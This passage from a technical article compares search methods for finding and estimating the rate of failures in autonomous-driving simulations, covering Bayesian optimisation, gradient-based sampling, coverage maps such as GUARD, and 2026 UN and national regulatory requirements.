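Ramezani and colleagues tested TuRBO and standard BO on benchmark control systems, including an automatic transmission and an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system. They repeated each search 20 times, with up to 1,000 simulations per search. They also tested two methods that don't use a statistical model. One alternates between corners of the parameter space and random points, and the other searches along random lines.

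The table shows the share of searches that found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those searches. The TuRBO results are for the version that uses the lower confidence bound.

| System and rule | Parameters | Standard BO | TuRBO | Corners and random points | Line search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission, rule 7 | 8 | 100% (165) | 100% (38) | 100% (130) | 100% (13) |
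| Transmission, rule 7 | 40 | 0% | 100% (242) | 0% | 100% (121) |
| Transmission, rule 8 | 8 | 95% (143) | 100% (79) | 100% (178) | 100% (26) |
| Transmission, rule 8 | 40 | 0% | 100% (300) | 0% | 100% (127) |
| Transmission, rule 2 | 40 | 100% (13) | 100% (87) | 100% (3) | 100% (187) |
| Chasing cars, rule 4 | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% | 10% (620) |
| Neural network controller, rule 2 | 12 | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 100% (83) | 80% (253) |
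| Aircraft | 3 | 25% (685) | 70% (303) | 5% (767) | 65% (530) |

On transmission rules 7 and 8, standard BO almost always succeeded with 8 parameters but never with 40. The extra parameters may not be the only reason, because the two versions also allow differently shaped inputs. Searching corners and random points also never succeeded with 40 parameters, so failures must have become much harder to find even for a method that doesn't depend on a model's accuracy. TuRBO still succeeded every time, but it needed about four to six times as many simulations as with 8 parameters.

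Over the 11 problems that Ramezani and colleagues classed as hard, TuRBO succeeded in 79.55% of searches on average, standard BO in 15.90%, and line search, which uses no statistical model, in 64.54%. Line search also needed fewer simulations than TuRBO on the 40-parameter transmission problems, so a statistical model was not essential even on those problems.

The location of the failures can matter more than the number of parameters. Standard BO found a failure of the 40-parameter transmission under rule 2 in 13 simulations because the failure was at the edges of the parameter ranges, which standard BO tends to test. TuRBO did badly on the neural network controller because its boxes seldom reached the edges, where the failures were. Driving failures are often near the edges too, so this tendency of standard BO, which hurts it in other applications, may sometimes help testers.

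Ramezani and colleagues also tried a version of BO that multiplies the acquisition function by the tester's guess about where failures lie, and gives that guess less weight as results come in. They set the guess to favour the edges of the search space. This version averaged 38.18% on the hard problems, where the guess was often wrong. None of the methods compared used gradients, and none of the systems tested was a complete driving stack.

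### Giving the Gaussian process derivatives

BO doesn't have to ignore gradients when they exist. The slope of a GP is itself normally distributed, so a measured slope can go into the model alongside the margins. For one parameter and the squared-exponential kernel, the covariances are

cov( J(x), J′(x′) ) = k(x, x′)·(x − x′)/ℓ²

cov( J′(x), J′(x′) ) = k(x, x′)·( 1/ℓ² − (x − x′)²/ℓ⁴ ).

In the cut-in example, the seed tests gave margins of 4 metres at a gap of 15 and 9 metres at a gap of 35. Suppose a backward pass at 15 metres also shows that the margin rises by 0.5 metres per metre of gap. The matrix K gains a row and a column for the slope:

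K = [16, 2.17, 0; 2.17, 16, 0.43; 0, 0.43, 0.16].

The prior mean of the slope is zero, and the prediction formulas are otherwise the same as before. They give:

| Gap | Predicted margin from the two tests | Predicted margin with the slope added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 5.46 ± 3.17 | 2.56 ± 2.02 |
| 25 m | 6.40 ± 2.37 | 8.68 ± 1.39 |
| 45 m | 8.91 ± 3.17 | 8.25 ± 3.12 |

From the two margins alone, the model estimated the slope at 15 metres as 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the slope was almost unknown. With the measured slope added, the model predicts that shorter gaps are more dangerous, and the estimated chance of a failure at 5 metres rises from 4% to 10%. The prediction for 45 metres barely changes because that point is three length-scales from the test at 15 metres. Bayesian optimisation can therefore use the slope near the test and still explore elsewhere, which plain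 gradient descent can't do.

With d parameters, each run adds one margin and d slopes, so n runs produce a matrix with n(d + 1) rows and columns. For 100 runs, the matrix has 16,100 rows and takes about 2 gigabytes of memory with 160 parameters, or 64,100 rows and 33 gigabytes with 640. Solving the equations directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so at 160 parameters, including the slopes makes this about 4 million times slower than using the margins alone.

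*Bayesian Optimization with Gradients* (Wu, Poloczek and colleagues, 2017) offers a way round this. Its method can keep only the slope of the margin in one automatically chosen direction per run and discard the rest of the gradient, which reduces the matrix to 2n rows, or 200 in both examples. In the paper's experiments, using derivatives reduced the number of evaluations needed to find good solutions, and the method matched or beat a wide range of others, both with and without gradients.

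A GP can also estimate the slope when the simulator doesn't provide one. In *Local Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Müller, von Rohr and Trimpe choose tests that reduce the GP's uncertainty about the slope at the current setting, then take a gradient step. In a simulation without noise, the most informative test is right next to the current setting, so the method is close to finite differences. Learning the slope in all d parameters can still take about d tests, although earlier results nearby may supply some of the information.

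Measured slopes can make a GP's predictions less accurate near a jump. In the earlier example of a planner that changes lanes at gaps above 20 metres, a test at 19 metres gives a margin of 4 and a slope of 1. Extrapolating from that slope predicts a margin of 5.5 at 20.5 metres, where the true margin is −0.5. The slope also lowers the model's uncertainty there, so the search is less likely to run the test that would reveal the failure.

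Wu and colleagues experimented on machine-learning tasks such as logistic regression and neural network training, not driving. Sinha and colleagues combined a GP with gradient-based sampling in their racing-game tests, but used no measured derivatives.

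## Whether a safety argument needs one failure, all failure types or a failure rate

Adding slopes to a Gaussian process can help Bayesian optimisation reach the lowest margin sooner, but testers don't always need to know the lowest margin. An engineer debugging a planner needs one bad crash that the simulator can replay, and Bayesian optimisation and gradient-based search can both find one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a car is safe enough for its operational domain. Its assessor will ask in which conditions the car fails and how often, and a list of severe crashes doesn't show either.

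### From a failure count to a failure rate

Suppose the gap is below 10 metres in 1% of real cut-ins, and the software fails in a fifth of those and never at longer gaps. The true failure rate is then 0.2%. A search that favours dangerous settings might run 900 of its 1,000 tests at short gaps and find about 180 failures. Dividing failures by tests would give a failure rate of about 18%, roughly 90 times the true rate.

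Importance weighting corrects this. If p(x) is the probability of test x in real traffic and q(x) is the probability that the search runs it, then

estimated rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Each short-gap test has a weight of 0.01/0.9, or 1/90, so the 180 failures count as 2 in 1,000, which is 0.2%. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.013 percentage points. With 1,000 randomly drawn cut-ins it would be 0.14 points, and random sampling would need about 110 times as many tests to do as well.

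The advantage disappears if the search runs too few tests in a region where the software also fails. Suppose the software also fails in 1 in 1,000 of the cut-ins with longer gaps, which raises the true rate to 0.3%. The search ran only 100 tests there, so each has a weight of 9.9. About 90% of the time none of them fails, and the estimate is 0.2%, a third too low. A single failure raises it to 1.2%, four times the true rate. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation is now 0.31 points, compared with 0.17 for random sampling. The best split for estimating the rate would put about 11% of the tests at short gaps, far more than their share of traffic but far less than a search for failures would put there.

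Weighting also requires the tester to know q(x). BO with a lower confidence bound always runs the test with the lowest bound, and gradient descent follows the slope, so neither has a useful q(x) to divide by. Methods that estimate a rate therefore use BO's model or the gradients to guide a random sampler.

### A map of safe and unsafe settings

A GP can also show where a system fails without estimating how often. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced GUARD, which divides the parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. If a run passes when its margin is at least c, the GP puts the chance of a pass at setting x at

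Φ( (μ(x) − c) / s(x) ).

In their main comparison, GUARD labels a setting safe if this chance is at least 70%, unsafe if it is 30% or less, and unknown otherwise. It picks the next test by maximising

β·s(x) − |μ(x) − c|,

which favours settings that are uncertain or close to the boundary. For example, let c be 1 metre and β be 0.5, and suppose the GP predicts a margin of −4 at one setting and 1.5 at another, both with a standard deviation of 1. A search for the worst case would run the first. GUARD runs the second, because one more severe crash would add little to what the model knows about where failures begin.

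Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios, such as cut-ins and motorway merges, with five parameters each. Every method had 1,000 tests per scenario. The baselines included a coarse grid and HiddenGems, which also searches for the boundary but first divides each parameter's range into bins. Tu and colleagues also ran GUARD with three standard BO acquisition functions in place of its own.

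| Method | Space labelled safe or unsafe | Share of the failing region found | Share of the "safe" region that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| GUARD with probability of improvement | 90.7% | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| GUARD with expected improvement | 91.8% | 50.7% | 7.0% |
| GUARD with lower confidence bound | 91.5% | 52.4% | 6.0% |
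| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Most of the improvement over the grid comes from the GP, since the three BO rules do nearly as well as GUARD's own. Tu and colleagues suggest that the BO rules did well because the failing regions were small, so even the most severe failures were close to a boundary. A tester who has run BO to find the worst case may therefore already have most of the data needed to map the failing regions.

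The map is weak evidence of safety. About one in 17 of the settings that GUARD labelled safe was a failure, and GUARD missed 41% of the failing region. A tester can require more than 70% confidence, but GUARD then labels more of the space unknown. The experiment may also overstate the GP's accuracy. To save computing, Tu and colleagues simulated a fine grid once and calculated the margins for all the tests by linear interpolation between its points. Interpolation turns every sudden jump in the margin into a ramp, which is easier for a GP to fit.

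The map is more useful for comparing software versions. When Tu and colleagues made the planner more aggressive, the share of the space that GUARD labelled unsafe rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and they could identify settings where only the new version failed. They could not have used the certificate by Ghosh and colleagues to compare the two versions, because it applies only to systems with no failures. Like the share of failing runs on the highway grid, these shares are not failure rates.

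### Failures and their rate from the same tests

In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo set out to find failures and estimate their rate together. They started from 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each of which a planner had re-driven 32 times in simulation. Neural networks compressed the situation at the start of each stretch into 12 numbers, which were the inputs to a GP. The score was based on the shortest time to collision, and the lowest-scoring 1% of stretches, about 449, counted as near-accidents.

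If pₙ(x) is the GP's predicted chance of a near-accident for stretch x after n tests, then pₙ(x)·(1 − pₙ(x)) is largest when that chance is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The method, called BAMS, chooses the tests it expects to reduce the average of this quantity over all the recorded stretches. Common situations count for more because they make up more of the recordings. BAMS can also run a smaller test, with 5 simulations of a stretch instead of 32, when that gives more information per unit of computation.

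Sinha and colleagues trained the GP on tests that together took as much computation as 50 full ones, the first 20 of them random. They then drew about 2,250 stretches at random, with probabilities based on the GP's predictions, and weighted the results. Because they knew the probabilities, the estimated rate is right on average even if the GP is wrong. The table gives the estimate's relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of the true rate.

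| How the final stretches were chosen | Near-accidents found | Relative variance of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| Difficulty model trained on earlier planners | 5.1% | 0.054 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 0.044 |
| GP trained on random tests | 36.8% | 0.057 |
| GP trained on chosen tests, full tests only | 38.8% | 0.0097 |
| BAMS, with cheap tests as well | 51.1% | 0.0085 |

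BAMS found roughly 230 near-accidents, compared with about 22 for random choice. Choosing the training tests carefully made little difference to the number found (38.8% against 36.8%), but it reduced the variance of the estimated rate about sixfold. As in the cut-in example, a sampler can find many failures and still estimate their rate badly.

The 16-fold reduction in variance compared with the random baseline is too generous to BAMS. The baseline gave each stretch a random score and sampled in proportion to it, which adds noise for no benefit. Simply drawing 2,250 stretches with equal probability would give a relative variance of about

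(1 − 0.01) / (0.01 × 2,250) = 0.044,

so the real reduction is about fivefold. By that standard, the difficulty model and the GP trained on random tests estimated the rate less precisely than plain random sampling, and the cross-entropy method only matched it. Sinha and colleagues note that cross-entropy had concentrated on some of the failure regions and neglected others.

A near-accident rate of 1% is high, so the experiment doesn't show how BAMS would perform if failures were a thousand times rarer. In that case, the 50 training tests probably wouldn't include any failures. BAMS also needs a graded score.

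### Estimating very small rates with gradients

Neural bridge sampling, the method behind the racing-game tests from 2020, uses gradients to estimate much smaller rates. In that work, Sinha and colleagues warn against the obvious approach of drawing tests from real traffic, moving each one down the slope of the margin and then weighting the results. A step from x to x − η∇J(x) squeezes some groups of tests together and spreads others apart. The weights have to correct for this by the factor

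| det( I − η∇²J(x) ) |,

which requires second derivatives of the whole simulation. These are usually far too expensive to compute, and at a kink they don't exist.

A two-variable example shows what can go wrong. The score is −min(|x₁|, x₂), and a test fails if it scores −3 or below. Both variables are standard normal, so about 3.6 tests in a million fail. Descent increases whichever of |x₁| and x₂ is smaller until the two are equal, so the tests pile up on two diagonal lines, although the failures fill two broad corners. The score's second derivative is zero except at the kinks, so the correction factor is 1 and doesn't account for this squeezing.

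Neural bridge sampling instead moves from ordinary traffic to failures in stages. In stage k, it samples tests in proportion to

p(x) · exp( −βₖ · max(J(x) − c, 0) ),

where J is the margin and c is the failure threshold. At β = 0 this is ordinary traffic. As β rises, safe tests become less likely while failures keep their full weight. With β at 3, a test that is 1 above the threshold keeps only 5% of its original weight. Within each stage, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves the tests like balls rolling over a surface, using the slope of p towards likely situations and the slope of J towards dangerous ones. This motion preserves volume, so it needs no second derivatives. The failure rate is a product of ratios between stages. A rate of 1 in 100,000, for example, can be the product of five ratios of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate.

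The full method also trains a neural network to reshape the parameter space so that successive stages overlap more. Sinha and colleagues compared versions with and without this network against random sampling and adaptive multilevel splitting, a staged method that does not use gradients of the margin. The table shows the relative squared error, averaged over ten repeats, for all the problems except the racing game.

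| Problem | True failure rate | Random sampling | Multilevel splitting | Gradients only | Gradients and reshaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-variable example | 3.6 in a million | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 16 in a million | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.095 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 in a million | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 in a million | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

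Gradients alone gave a smaller error than multilevel splitting on two of these problems and a larger error on the other two. The full method was the most accurate on all four, but nobody tested reshaping without gradients, so it is unclear how much the gradients contributed to its accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues also counted a simulation with its gradient as one run, although a backward pass can make it two or three times as long. For the car in the valley, the full method's error was about 2.5 times smaller than that of random sampling, so the extra computing could cancel the advantage. For the first rocket, whose test had 100 parameters describing gusts of wind, the error was about 100 times smaller, so the full method would still have an advantage.

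Each estimate took between 50,000 and 100,000 runs. At a minute per run, 50,000 runs would take one computer about 35 days. In the two-variable example, random sampling was more efficient when more than about 1 in 1,000 tests failed. The method therefore suits fast simulators and very rare failures, while BAMS trains its model on a few dozen slow tests.

A formal proof showed that the controller for the car in the valley would perform well from every starting position in a range, but the proof assumed that the car started at rest. When the car started with a small random speed, the controller failed in 16 runs per million.

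### When descent keeps finding the same failure

Plain descent is also poor at finding different types of failure, because most starting points can lead to the same low point. If 95% of starts lead to one type of crash and 5% to another, a tester needs 20 descents on average to see the rarer type, and until then has no sign that it exists. More accurate gradients don't help, because descent still follows the same slopes.

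Seyam and colleagues spread their attacks across a grid of approach angles and contact times using MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search algorithm. It compares a new attack only with the one already in its cell, so it keeps a cut-in that comes within a metre of the tested car even if a head-on attack in another cell comes closer.

Seyam and colleagues found six types of attack without specifying any of them beforehand. However, they kept only the closest attack from each grid, so each starting scene contributed one attack to the final set, and the variety comes from using many scenes. They did not compare the grid with ordinary restarts, so it is hard to say how much the grid added.

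A grid also depends on the descriptors that define its cells. Two crashes with the same angle and timing end up in the same cell even if the planner misjudged the other car's speed in one crash and chose the wrong lane in the other. The number of filled cells doesn't measure how often the failures would occur, because the grid keeps both rare and common attacks. BO can use the same idea, and the boxes that Gangopadhyay and colleagues removed around each failure served a similar purpose.

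### Whether the crash could happen, and whether the car could have avoided it

Searches for the worst case can produce driving that no real vehicle could manage. Seyam and colleagues limit this by searching over acceleration and steering instead of positions, and by penalising attacks that leave the road, come too close to other vehicles or involve unrealistic jerks.

In one study, a crash counts as avoidable if a solver, with the attacker's path held fixed, can find a path that clears it by at least 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the solver is given the attacker's full path in advance, which a real driver wouldn't have. Hanselmann and colleagues instead tested whether a rule-based driver escaped the crash, and Rempe and colleagues tested whether an optimiser could find a way to avoid it. Because the standards differ, the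 shares of crashes judged avoidable, between about 75% and 87%, can't be used to rank the methods.

Even a drivable, avoidable attack may be too rare to matter. A rate estimate needs no separate filter for this, because a failure that almost never occurs in traffic barely affects the rate. But the estimate needs an accurate p(x), and Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and the real distribution could make a tester overconfident. BAMS starts from recordings instead of inventing traffic, but recordings can miss rare situations. A situation that arises once in a million stretches of driving has only about a 4% chance of appearing among 44,911 recorded stretches.

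If the concern is sabotage, as in the cruise-control attacks, the tester needs to find the worst case. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is the wrong measure because the attacker chooses the situation.

### What regulators ask for in 2026

New United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, June 2026). The rules are not yet in force. Draft Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations notice, 30 July 2026).

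The regulation relies on safety management, a safety case and monitoring on the road more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a March session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle rules. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the provisions on testing. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these provisions. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios, use "appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space", and state their metrics and targets for judging coverage of the operational domain. Assessors then look at the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

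According to a recital published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's own approval rules set parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. Neither this recital nor the UN provisions that Foretellix quotes name a search method.

China has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026 (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). In January, China's delegate told a UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The United States is at an earlier stage. Its road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comment on a draft UN technical regulation in January, partly to inform possible domestic action. By October, NHTSA had listed potential chapters for guidance, including one on verification and validation (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

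Under the UN wording, a manufacturer could presumably use a grid, a GP map or weighted random sampling to argue for coverage, if it can justify the metric and the target. Crashes found by gradient descent would be harder to use this way, because they show that the manufacturer looked for critical situations but not which parts of the parameter space are safe.
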